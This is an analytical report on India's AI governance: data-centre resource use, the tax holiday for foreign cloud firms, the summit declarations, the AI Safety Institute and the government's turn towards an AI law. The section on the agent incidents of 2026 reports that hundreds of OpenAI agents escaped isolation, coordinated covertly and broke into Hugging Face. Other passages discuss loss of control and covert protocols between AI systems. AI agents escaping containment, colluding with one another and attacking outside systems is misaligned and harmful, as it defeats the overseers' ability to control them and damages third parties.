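The largest new AI data centres draw about a gigawatt of power. One that ran at full load all year would use 1 GW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). India's grid supplied about 1,700 TWh in the financial year 2024–25, so the data centre would add roughly 0.5 per cent to that total.

Water use varies much more, because it depends on the cooling system. Microsoft reported an average of 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour for its data centres in its 2024 financial year. In 2016, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour for American data centres. The table applies both figures to one gigawatt, to India's data-centre capacity in 2025, and to the demand a minister projected for 2031–32 in *India's data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*.

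| Load, running all year | Electricity | Share of India's 2024–25 supply | Water used on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 0.5% | 2.6 to 16 billion litres |
| 1.5 GW (capacity in 2025) | 13 TWh | 0.8% | 4 to 24 billion litres |
| 13.56 GW (projected for 2031–32) | 119 TWh | 7% | 36 to 214 billion litres |

These figures are upper limits for electricity, since data centres seldom run at full load and India's total supply will be larger by 2031. Even so, data centres would go from negligible to a major consideration in national planning within about six years.

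The strain is greater locally because existing data centres cluster in and around a few cities, including Mumbai, Hyderabad and Bengaluru. One gigawatt is about a quarter of Mumbai's peak demand. Bengaluru ran badly short of water in 2024. The water for a one-gigawatt site would supply about 50,000 to 320,000 people at India's planning norm of 135 litres per person per day. Operators can reduce their water use with sealed cooling systems that reuse water, but these often need more electricity.

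The Federal says that India depends on coal for 72 per cent of its electricity, which is close to the 2024–25 share of a little over 70 per cent. Coal makes up less than half of India's generating capacity but a larger share of its output, because coal plants run for many more hours than solar panels do. Data centres also run at night, so an operator that buys solar power still needs batteries or another source. Indian rules allow older coal plants to consume up to 3.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, power stations could consume some 20 billion litres a year to supply a one-gigawatt data centre on the ordinary grid, more than the data centre itself would use.

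The guidelines do little about this. Their seventh sutra encourages smaller models, but the government relies on existing environmental law for binding rules. It told Parliament in August that AI data centres need no separate environmental clearance, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026). They still need clearance as buildings if their built-up area exceeds 20,000 square metres, and state authorities then examine the supply of fresh water, especially in dry regions. Pollution boards also regulate water use and waste water.

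A gigawatt campus would almost certainly exceed that threshold, so critics would be wrong to say that the largest projects escape review. The rule is less suited to smaller projects because it is based on floor space, and AI equipment uses far more power per square metre than older servers. A compact data centre could therefore use a lot of water and electricity without needing clearance.

### The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

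National Herald objects that the government offers technology companies tax breaks and resources without an accountability framework. Haksar does not name a tax break, but the obvious candidate is the tax holiday that the finance minister proposed in the national budget on 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit. It would run until 2047 and apply to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India.

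If an American company serves customers in Brazil from servers in Mumbai, Indian tax officials might argue that India can tax part of the profit. The company could avoid the argument by putting the servers in another country. Under the tax holiday, India gives up its claim on that income. The company must serve its Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The reseller and the Indian business that runs the data centre both pay tax in the normal way.

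A second measure applies when the data-centre business and the foreign company belong to the same group. Tax officials will accept the data-centre business's accounts if it reports a profit of 15 per cent on its costs. For example, if it spends Rs 100 crore running the site, it can declare Rs 15 crore in profit without a dispute over whether its parent should have paid it more.

The public loses revenue only on data centres that companies would have built in India anyway, and large companies already had reasons to build in a market of that size. A data centre that would otherwise have gone to Singapore brings India some jobs, construction work and local tax, though data centres employ few people once they are running.

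Haksar's point about timing is stronger than her point about tax. A government has the most influence over a company before granting it a concession. The conditions in the budget speech covered where the company sells and how it reports profit, but did not require it to use less water, reserve computing power for Indian researchers or submit its AI models for testing. The government can still impose such duties by law, but a company promised a concession until 2047 will have a good argument against changing the terms.

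### Large companies and the IndiGo comparison

The Federal warns that AI will produce companies too big to regulate, citing IndiGo, India's dominant airline, as an example. In January 2024 the aviation regulator announced new limits on pilots' working hours to reduce fatigue. The last of these took effect on 1 November 2025. In early December IndiGo cancelled thousands of flights because it did not have enough pilots available under the new rules.

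The article says that the airline "chose" to ground the flights. IndiGo blamed poor planning, among other things, and there is little evidence that the shutdown was deliberate. But the regulator's reaction supports the article's broader point. It exempted IndiGo from some of the limits until February 2026 because passengers were stranded across the country. The authorities also cut the airline's schedule by 10 per cent and later fined it Rs 22 crore, a small sum for a company of its size. The regulator had a binding rule, nearly two years' notice and the power to withdraw licences, but it still temporarily relaxed the rule because enforcing it would have hurt the public more than the company.

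The episode is a poor argument for simply replacing voluntary guidelines with law. It suggests that a regulator must check well before the deadline whether a dominant firm is ready to comply, and that people need an alternative if it is not.

The comparison fails in two respects. Rival airlines could not find spare aircraft and crews within a week, whereas a small company that uses one AI model to draft emails can usually switch to another in a day. No AI company is known to hold as large a share of the whole Indian AI market as IndiGo holds of the airline market. But a hospital that has built its records system around one supplier is closer to the stranded passenger's position. The aviation regulator could at least cut IndiGo's schedule, while nobody in India licenses AI companies.

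The government's answer to the concentration of computing power is the shared pool of GPUs. In a document on the summit, the Press Information Bureau contrasts this with the situation in countries where a few corporations control advanced computing and so decide "who gets to innovate". Of the 190 projects approved by March, 76 belonged to start-ups and small firms, and 27 to academics and researchers. Many of these firms and researchers could not have paid full price for GPU access.

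Critics object that large companies own much of the pool. The suppliers include Jio Platforms, part of Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group; Tata Communications; and Yotta, which belongs to the Hiranandani property group. With 14 or 15 suppliers and prices set by the lowest bid, none can easily overcharge the government today. Business Standard reports a more serious long-term risk, that larger companies will lock up data-centre space and electricity even if chips become easier to buy. A subsidy on chip rental would not reduce that risk.

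The government's aims of building a model that can compete with the best and spreading opportunity are also in tension, because sharing its subsidised chips widely would leave most users with too few to build such a model. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Akshita Singh that India should give the chips to a few strong teams, because the largest models benefit from scale. Subbarao preferred basic allocations for researchers, with more for start-ups that deliver results.

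### Aadhaar, UPI and AI

The government also wants to connect AI to India's digital public infrastructure, shared systems on which both the state and companies can build services. The best known are Aadhaar, a digital identity linked to fingerprints and other biometric data, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. The February briefing, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, recommends this integration so that AI reaches more people.

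There is a good case for building AI services on existing public digital systems. A start-up that can use existing identity and payment systems does not have to build its own, so it can compete with larger companies. The government's new farming service, Bharat-VISTAAR, combines a farmer's identity and crop practices with the knowledge of public institutions to give advice in several languages. India has also run such systems for hundreds of millions of people, which few other governments have done.

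Amber Sinha wrote in Tech Policy Press that the Indian government views all emerging technologies, including AI, through the lens of digital public infrastructure. Sinha saw an advantage in this, since India is a recognised authority on digital public infrastructure but not on AI models. The weakness is that the two technologies fail differently. Both sides can see whether a UPI payment has arrived, but a model that scores loan applications may be wrong about thousands of people without anyone noticing. A bank can use Aadhaar to establish who an applicant is, but not to check whether the model treated her fairly.

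UPI is also a doubtful example of how to prevent concentration. Mishra points out that Google and Walmart lead it. Google Pay and PhonePe, which Walmart controls, together handle more than 80 per cent of payments. The organisation that runs UPI announced in 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments, but it has repeatedly delayed enforcing the limit, and in 2024 it postponed enforcement until the end of 2026. It had the same problem as the aviation regulator, because forcing customers off the two apps would have disrupted the payments it wanted to protect. UPI is a closer parallel to AI than IndiGo is, because it is a digital market that the state designed to be open.

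Mishra also cites criticism that Aadhaar has kept people without an identity number from getting subsidised food. AI could make such exclusions harder to challenge. A shopkeeper can see what went wrong when a fingerprint reader rejects a labourer's worn fingers, but may be unable to explain or override a model's decision to flag her household as probably ineligible.

### Hospitals, schools and regulators

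Haksar's evidence that hospitals and colleges are not ready is weak. She relies mainly on the robot dog episode at the summit, which has little bearing on how a hospital would use AI. Her conclusion is still plausible, and the drafting committee partly agreed when it admitted that officials often lack the knowledge to evaluate AI purchases.

To follow the guidelines, a district hospital that buys software to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays would need someone to check that the software works on its own patients and its own X-ray machine, which may be old. Doctors would need the time and confidence to overrule the software, and the hospital would have to record errors and answer complaints. Existing law would help somewhat, because diagnostic software counts as a medical device and needs approval, but approval does not show that the software works well at that hospital. A school that buys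 a program to grade essays has no comparable regulator.

The government's training figures are large but mostly concern people outside government. Its programmes support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and it counts 570 data labs, which teach skills such as labelling data. These should produce engineers and data workers. The briefing also recommends training officials, regulators and police, but gives no deadline or number of people trained. Subbarao also sees a shortage of researchers who can design new kinds of models or study how models reach their answers, a gap that general AI courses will not fill.

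Vaishnaw announced a partial solution in October. The government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only these will be able to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. This is sensible when expertise is scarce, because a small department would not have to assess a supplier from scratch. However, a hospital could not tell from the list whether a particular product suits its patients, and a demanding approval process could favour the large firms that critics already worry about.

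### Does a country need frontier models to govern AI?

The Federal asks whether India can shape AI governance, at home or abroad, without becoming a major AI power. It quotes the Economist's description of India as "a bystander in the two-horse race to develop frontier models", meaning the race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI models.

India can mostly govern AI within its borders even when the models are built abroad, because most AI rules concern use and the users are in India. A regulator can require a bank to test a loan model for caste bias whether the model came from Bengaluru or California. The European Union has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, although most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. Testing a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so even the idle part of India's GPU pool could support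 a lot of testing, though people who know what to test are scarcer than computing power.

India has a harder time influencing how companies build the models. To find out whether a new model could help someone design a weapon, testers may need access to it before release, with its safeguards switched off. A developer can refuse, and India has no leading developer of its own that it could learn from or order to cooperate. India's main leverage is its market for AI services, which is one of the largest in the world. It could make access to that market depend on testing.

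The threat to block a foreign model has to be believable, and the doubt about frontier models has some merit here. If banks, hospitals and ministries all rely on one foreign model, the government will hesitate to block it, much as the aviation regulator hesitated to ground IndiGo. A reliable substitute would strengthen India's position. It would only have to keep essential services running, which Indian or open-weight models could do without matching the best in the world.

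## The shift from AI safety to AI for development

The declaration that governments adopted at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "rights". Critics are right that this is a big change from the first summit in 2023, though the change began in Paris in 2025. Safety received less attention in New Delhi but lost no legal protection, because the earlier texts were not binding either. India's own guidelines deal with risk more fully than the declaration, though they leave most of the safeguards voluntary.

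### Three meanings of "AI safety"

People in this dispute use "AI safety" for three different aims:

- preventing catastrophe, such as an advanced system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control;
- preventing everyday harm to users, such as a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice;
- protecting rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, against both companies and the state.

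Preventing catastrophes, reducing everyday harm and protecting rights are overlapping aims, but they call for different measures. To prevent a catastrophe, testers may need to examine a model before its release. Ordinary product testing and a good complaints process catch much everyday harm. Protecting rights requires a law that also binds the government, because software can violate rights even when it works perfectly, for example when a police camera correctly identifies everyone at a peaceful protest.

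Critics of the summit disagree about which aim it dropped. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Brakel complained that risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" did not reach the official outcome. Amnesty International is mainly concerned with rights. Haksar, in National Herald, notes the move away from safety but doesn't define safety, and her examples, such as caste bias, are mostly about rights.

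Some critics had also disliked the AI safety agenda of 2023. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, argued that earlier promises covered only "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and largely neglected labour, competition and children's safety online.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries (including India) and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". People remember the Bletchley declaration for that warning, but it also covered bias, privacy and human rights. Its signatories welcomed "development-orientated approaches" that would help poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home.

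The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again including India, described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks become severe without safeguards. Ten countries and the EU, but not India, also signed a leaders' declaration at the summit. Separately, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

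The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired with France, dropped "safety" from its title and became the AI Action Summit. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union supported its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which called for help for developing countries. The statement set no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

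| | Bletchley Park 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons and loss of human oversight | General references to safety and security | No mention |
| Everyday harm | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | All risks from current and future systems | Inequality, false information | "Potential security aspects" |
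| Human rights | Included | Included | Included | No mention |
| Development | One aim among several | One of three priorities, as "inclusivity" | A main theme | The main theme |
| Next step | Joint research and national policies | Thresholds for severe risk | Help for developing countries | Voluntary platforms and guides |
| Support | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 |

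The table does not fully support *Trust in what we see* (2026), by WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. The paper describes both Bletchley Park and Paris as dominated by catastrophic risk, which is fair for the debate at Bletchley Park but not for Paris. Some policymakers told Nolan that New Delhi was a natural progression from Paris, where priorities had already begun to move from governance to commerce.

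### What the New Delhi declaration commits governments to

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. In the final text of the AI Impact Summit (2026), they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The projects are:

- a charter on wider access to computing power and other AI resources;
- the Global AI Impact Commons, which would help countries copy successful uses of AI;
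- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice;
- a network of scientific institutions;
- a platform for exchanging lessons on using AI for social empowerment;
- principles for retraining workers, with a guide to workforce development;
- principles for energy-efficient AI, with a guide to infrastructure.

The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to a safety measure. A hospital in Kenya could use it to find a bias test that it could not have developed alone, but nobody has to run such a test or publish the result. The signatories also recognise the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Governments can pass laws under this wording, but it does not call for any. Nolan describes the declaration as an attempt to ensure ethical safeguards and transparency, which is slightly generous because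 neither term appears in it.

Governments had settled the passage on security before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, already contained the wording published in the final declaration on 21 February. An earlier draft may have been stronger.

India got a wider coalition than France had, with signatories including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, but the text does not require any signatory to change what it does. That probably helped to win American support. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his summit speech and advised countries to build on American technology.

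In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading AI companies, including some Indian ones, promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Better testing could reduce everyday harm, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language in which it has had less safety training. But neither promise resembles the one companies made in Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, still called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

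### How the guidelines treat risk

Ravindran's committee had gone further three months earlier, listing loss of control as one of six categories of risk in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. It warned that AI systems might "create covert protocols" and cooperate with each other in ways that spread disinformation or cause "disruptive loss of control".

The committee also proposed that people be able to review and override AI systems at critical points. Systems that act too quickly for this, such as those used in high-speed share trading, should have circuit breakers that stop them automatically. Critical sectors should have regular testing and audit trails. The committee recommended that the government "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, which is stronger wording than the encouragement in most of the document. It also singled out children, warning that recommendation engines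 exploit their developing brains to hold their attention.

The seventh sutra, on safety, is less specific. It asks for systems that minimise harm, detect anomalies and give early warning.

The "innovation over restraint" sutra applies only when other things are equal, so its effect is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a state health department can launch a diagnostic tool now or wait three months for independent tests. The sutra does not decide the question, because the untested tool carries more risk. An official who wants to launch quickly could still cite the sutra's title as justification.

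The document has more serious gaps on catastrophic risk. Many readers will read no further than its ten-point overview, which lists five of the six risk categories and omits loss of control. Its national security examples include cyberattacks and autonomous weapons but not chemical or biological weapons, although India had endorsed the Seoul statement on them. Most importantly, the committee chose to govern the uses of AI and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". That leaves a gap if a model becomes dangerous in its developer's laboratory, before it has users.

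### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre coordinates research at other institutions. Ravindran's committee wanted it to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. Besides testing systems and drafting standards, it would explain how existing laws apply to AI, forecast effects on jobs and privacy, and train people in AI safety. It would also give the AI Governance Group risk assessments and updates on companies' compliance. The committee did not propose giving it the power to demand access to a model or delay a model's release.

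The institute has modest funding. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme, for which the government originally set aside about Rs 20 crore (a little over $2 million), or 0.2 per cent of the mission's total outlay. Britain gave the team that became its AI safety institute an initial £100 million, roughly fifty times as much. India's institute can also draw on university researchers and subsidised chips.

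There is little public evidence of what the institute itself has tested. The mission has supported research on reducing bias, explaining models' decisions and making models forget particular data, and the committee asked for this work to continue. The research is useful against everyday harm and some violations of rights, but it does not replace testing whether a new model can break into a bank's computers.

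The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) appeared 20 months after the government announced one. The headline is technically wrong, but the institute's low public profile makes the mistake understandable. The piece warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

### Did development displace protection?

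As the summit closed on 20 February, Erika Guevara Rosas of Amnesty International said its rhetoric "stood in stark contrast" to the harmful use of AI in India. In Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), she accused the state of using AI for "authoritarian practices" and said marginalised communities faced constant harm. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* lists predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare among the uses that concern Amnesty. It also quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation as saying that the summit "promises little more than spectacle".

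Critics argue that AI systems already harm people in India, and that voluntary promises will not stop a company or government that benefits from those systems. They say the summit produced only such promises and reduced the pressure for binding rules by letting participants look responsible. In the AI Now Institute's words, this created "the illusion of progress".

The second step is plausible, especially for governments, and the summit's documents support the third. The fourth is harder to prove. Within eight months of the summit, the Indian government had promised a consultation paper on AI regulation, so any relief from pressure was brief.

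The claim that development "displaced" enforceable protection also needs qualification, because the earlier summits had not created any. Governments could ignore what they signed at Bletchley Park as freely as what they signed in New Delhi. They did give up an agreed description of the dangers, which campaigners could quote back at them. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, was more measured in its criticism. It objected to the silence on human rights but acknowledged that purely voluntary results followed "the model seen in previous summits", and it valued the chance for Global South countries to make agreements with one another.

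Defenders of the shift reply that most of the world has more urgent problems with AI than losing control of a model. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) pointed out that India is not building the most advanced systems, so the wider adoption of AI and its consequences are a more immediate concern. A safe model is no use to a farmer if it does not understand her language. Delay can also do harm, for example in a district with no radiologist, where software could read the X-rays. WITNESS called the turn towards the informal economy, cheaper AI and access to computing power "a welcome shift", and noted that civil society had long asked for these things.

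AI development and safety work can also use the same resources. Ravindran's committee pointed out that developers need representative Indian data to check whether a system is fair, and computing power to test its safeguards. A good dataset of spoken Tamil, for example, helps a company improve its product and helps regulators find where the product fails.

But safety and development do compete for money and officials' time, and the mission's budget has favoured development. Better access to AI also does not help people who never chose to use it, such as a passer-by whose face a police camera scans. WITNESS itself concluded that a development agenda without a human rights framework is "incomplete". Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) went further, arguing that AI governance must start with human rights.

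### A test case: automated welfare

Welfare is a good test of the shift from AI safety to AI for development because it is a development programme in which mistakes can leave families hungry. In April 2024, according to JURIST, Amnesty warned that automated systems in India and elsewhere could deny people benefits because of flawed data, biased algorithms and too little human oversight.

The southern Indian state of Telangana had already had this problem with Samagra Vedika, software it used to match people's records across government databases and judge whether they qualified for subsidised food. In 2024 Al Jazeera published an investigation by The Reporters' Collective that described a widow who did not get the food because the software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the ration cards it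 had cancelled. About 7.5 per cent of the applicants whose cases the state had reviewed by that July turned out to be eligible.

Even fairly accurate software can make many such mistakes. Suppose a state runs it on a million households, of which 50,000 are not entitled to the food. If the software catches 95 per cent of those 50,000 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it flags 47,500 households correctly and 19,000 wrongly. Nearly three in ten of the households it flags are therefore entitled to the food.

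So far, development and safety require the same thing in this case, which has nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. The state wants to feed poor people, and software that cuts them off defeats that purpose. Testing the software on local names, which often have several spellings in English, would serve both goals.

The goals conflict once the software flags a household. The obvious safeguard is to send an official to each flagged household before stopping its food, but that means 66,500 visits, which cost money and delay the savings that justified the software. A department under pressure to cut spending has a strong reason to skip the visits unless a law or court requires them, as a court did in Telangana.

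The committee recommended human oversight at critical points and complaint channels in several languages, so the guidelines would help a state that chose to follow them. The New Delhi declaration offers a place to exchange good practice. Neither document gives a family the right to keep receiving food while it disputes the decision. The National Food Security Act of 2013 offers a remedy through district grievance officers and state food commissions, but a family may have to pursue it after the food has stopped. In this case, the critics are right about enforcement, though a well-designed development programme would include much the same protection, as their opponents argue.

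### The agent incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents at several American laboratories broke out of their test environments, and the Indian debate shifted back towards catastrophic risks. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

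These figures come from *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), published on 20 September. Ravindran had chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines. He and Jayat Joshi still considered them "thoughtfully drawn up", but wanted full-time experts to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently. They also called for rules giving different users different levels of access, and for mandatory incident reporting instead of the guidelines' voluntary database. The committee's warning about covert cooperation between AI systems had proved accurate within a year.

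The incidents exposed the weakness of regulating only the uses of AI. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed the model, and they harmed a company outside the laboratory. Indian developers also rely on Hugging Face, so an accident at the frontier can harm India even if India neither built nor bought the model. This weakens the argument that frontier safety is mainly a problem for other countries.

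Even so, the government maintained that there was no reason to slow India's AI efforts, because they centred on applications and models for people's needs, as Business Standard reported in September. Others disagreed about how much should be binding:

- Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a company that tests AI, told Business Standard that India needed an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI. It should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay a release. Low-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards.
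- Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, preferred to leave models under voluntary rules and bind those who deploy them in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale.
- MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wanted India to campaign for a temporary, verifiable pause. Independent evaluators would work inside the leading laboratories, and governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more tests or a halt.
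- Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

Padmanabhuni's company would gain from compulsory testing, but his case for it does not depend on that, because a voluntary body cannot make a reluctant developer delay a release. He also wanted tests to cover Indian languages, accents, caste and religion, which would make the same regulator useful against everyday harm. Mangalwedhe's plan would do more for the rejected job applicant or the family that lost its food, and it would spare start-ups that only build on foreign models, but it would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face.

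MK's proposal is the only one of the four aimed at the laboratories where the incidents happened, but India cannot carry it out alone. The article criticised the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose leaders had just met in New Delhi, for a declaration that mentioned safety but included no call for restraint on frontier development. It also warned against letting American and Chinese companies use a pause to protect their lead. That concern brings development back into the safety debate, because countries without frontier models would have to accept limits on a technology they are still trying to obtain.

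After President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact on 29 September, Indian industry experts advised against copying it. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that they wanted a framework that suited India's languages, scale and emphasis on applications, and that involved civil society and users as well as companies. They worried about large cyberattacks, election interference, fraud and deepfakes. They disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough, and many favoured a mixture.

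Of these ideas, mandatory incident reporting would be the easiest for India to introduce, because companies already have to report cyberattacks to CERT-In. The government could extend that duty to AI systems that escape their limits or act without permission. Foreign laboratories would be harder to cover, and a reporting rule works only if the company knows what has happened. According to Ravindran and Joshi, OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what its agents had done.

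## How government and industry responded, and the turn towards an AI law

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the Indian government went from saying it did not need a general AI law to saying it did. By 6 December 2026 it had not published the consultation paper meant to prepare for such a law, and it blamed the delay on advances in AI models. The February critics had also wanted binding rules, but the officials who came to support a law gave their own reasons, mainly cyberattacks, deepfakes and the age of the existing legislation.

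### Replies to the critics

Neither the government nor any company appears to have published a reply to National Herald's article or The Federal's. The closest to a reply is a comment that Ashish Tulsankar, the Mumbai entrepreneur, gave to The Federal's writer. Ministers and companies did speak about the same issues, but for other reasons.

Tulsankar told The Federal that India stood "in the middle" of the world's approaches, with broad principles, existing laws and a few new committees. He said that India had already introduced large digital systems successfully and that the guidelines "connect to real laws and regulators", but that India had no single strict AI law, much of the framework was voluntary, and many small organisations could not afford to comply properly. He expected strong results in some places and weak ones in others for at least the next few years.

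Tulsankar's prediction of uneven results makes sense. A large bank already answers to the Reserve Bank and employs compliance staff, who can take on AI compliance too. A ten-person company that sells attendance software to schools has no compliance staff and probably no regulator overseeing its product. A law could force the small company to act, but would not fund the staff it needs. His remarks therefore support practical help and lighter duties on low-risk products as much as compulsion, although he proposed neither the help nor the lighter duties.

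The same article reports that Meta's Rob Sherman objected at the summit to the IT Rules' three-hour limit for removing online content. He was not responding to the article.

### The defence of existing law

The government had sent mixed signals about AI legislation long before the guidelines. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law", as Mohanty and Sahu recount in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a paper for the research centre Carnegie India. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI. In March 2024 the ministry suddenly told companies to get permission before releasing certain models, but it withdrew that advisory after sharp criticism.

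The November 2025 guidelines settled the matter for a while. Amlan Mohanty, one of their lead authors, defended the voluntary approach in *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW, arguing that it gives developers more freedom to innovate while managing risks responsibly. On 16 December S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told the business association Assocham that the government would avoid a new law unless it was "absolutely necessary". He said that India already had many laws and that he was always inclined against adding another (*Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, The Week, 2025).

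Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the formal version of this position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, saying that "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage". A horizontal law covers every sector. Prasada described the guidelines as risk-based, evidence-led and proportional, and said that sector regulators would enforce the rules within their own legal powers. His strongest claim became the headline of the official statement, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

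That claim is misleading. A voluntary document cannot forbid anyone to deploy a high-risk system. A company that ranks job applicants with a biased model may be breaking an older statute, but the guidelines add nothing to its legal risk. Prasada came close to admitting this in the same statement, saying that the guidelines created no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies". The government had therefore conceded much of the February critics' case on accountability two months before they made it, though it did not regard the lack of these mechanisms as a fault.

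At the summit, Vaishnaw mostly defended what the government had already done. He said three countries wanted to base their own frameworks on India's new rules for synthetic content (Asianet Newsable's *India's techno-legal AI regulation a global benchmark* (2026)). On copyright, he talked of techno-legal ways to pay the authors and film-makers whose work companies use to train models (Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026)).

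He did ask for new law in one area, telling the summit on 20 February that India had "to create a new legal framework for cybersecurity", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). A cybersecurity law is much narrower than an AI law. It could require a bank to protect its systems against an AI-assisted attack, for instance, but would not require the bank to check its loan model for caste bias.

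### The change of position, April to September 2026

The first sign of a wider law came in late April, when the newly created AI Governance and Economic Group was reported to be planning a legal framework for AI companies. Vaishnaw went further in a June interview with the news agency PTI, saying that the country needed a new law because the world of AI was very different from the one in which Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. IAPP dates the interview to 11 June, but exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) appeared on 10 June, so the interview must have taken place slightly earlier. IAPP also said the government might put its AI provisions into a long-planned overhaul of the 2000 Act instead of a separate statute.

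Krishnan, who had been reluctant in December, followed on 3 July. At a cybersecurity event, he said that existing law had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes, but that new threats might need more. "We may need to make a new law," he said, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. He presented this as consistent with his earlier position, since he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation "when the time is right". In The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), he said that officials could prepare a draft but that he could not say when legislation would come out.

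On 9 July Krishnan said that the ministry would start talking to different groups and begin drafting, according to IAPP. The government was more cautious in Parliament later that month. Replying to the opposition member Manish Tewari, it said that it was still consulting and would follow the normal legislative process "if new laws become necessary" (Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*). Ministries tend to word parliamentary answers carefully, so this does not necessarily mean that it was having second thoughts, but the government had not yet committed to a bill.

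In September, after the summer's AI agent incidents, the government still saw no reason to slow India's AI efforts. Ravindran called for mandatory incident reporting that month.

### The promised paper and the delay

Vaishnaw made his firmest promise on 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. He said the government would publish a consultation paper within a month as the basis for regulations, and that safety would be "the most important point". According to The New Indian Express, the paper would also cover deepfakes, harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society was left behind.

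He qualified the promise by repeating that law alone could not regulate AI and that India also needed techno-legal solutions, and by saying that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. The quoted remark could mean strict duties for companies or more self-regulation backed by a statute. Aryan reports that industry would have a significant role in implementing the rules, which is compatible with either reading.

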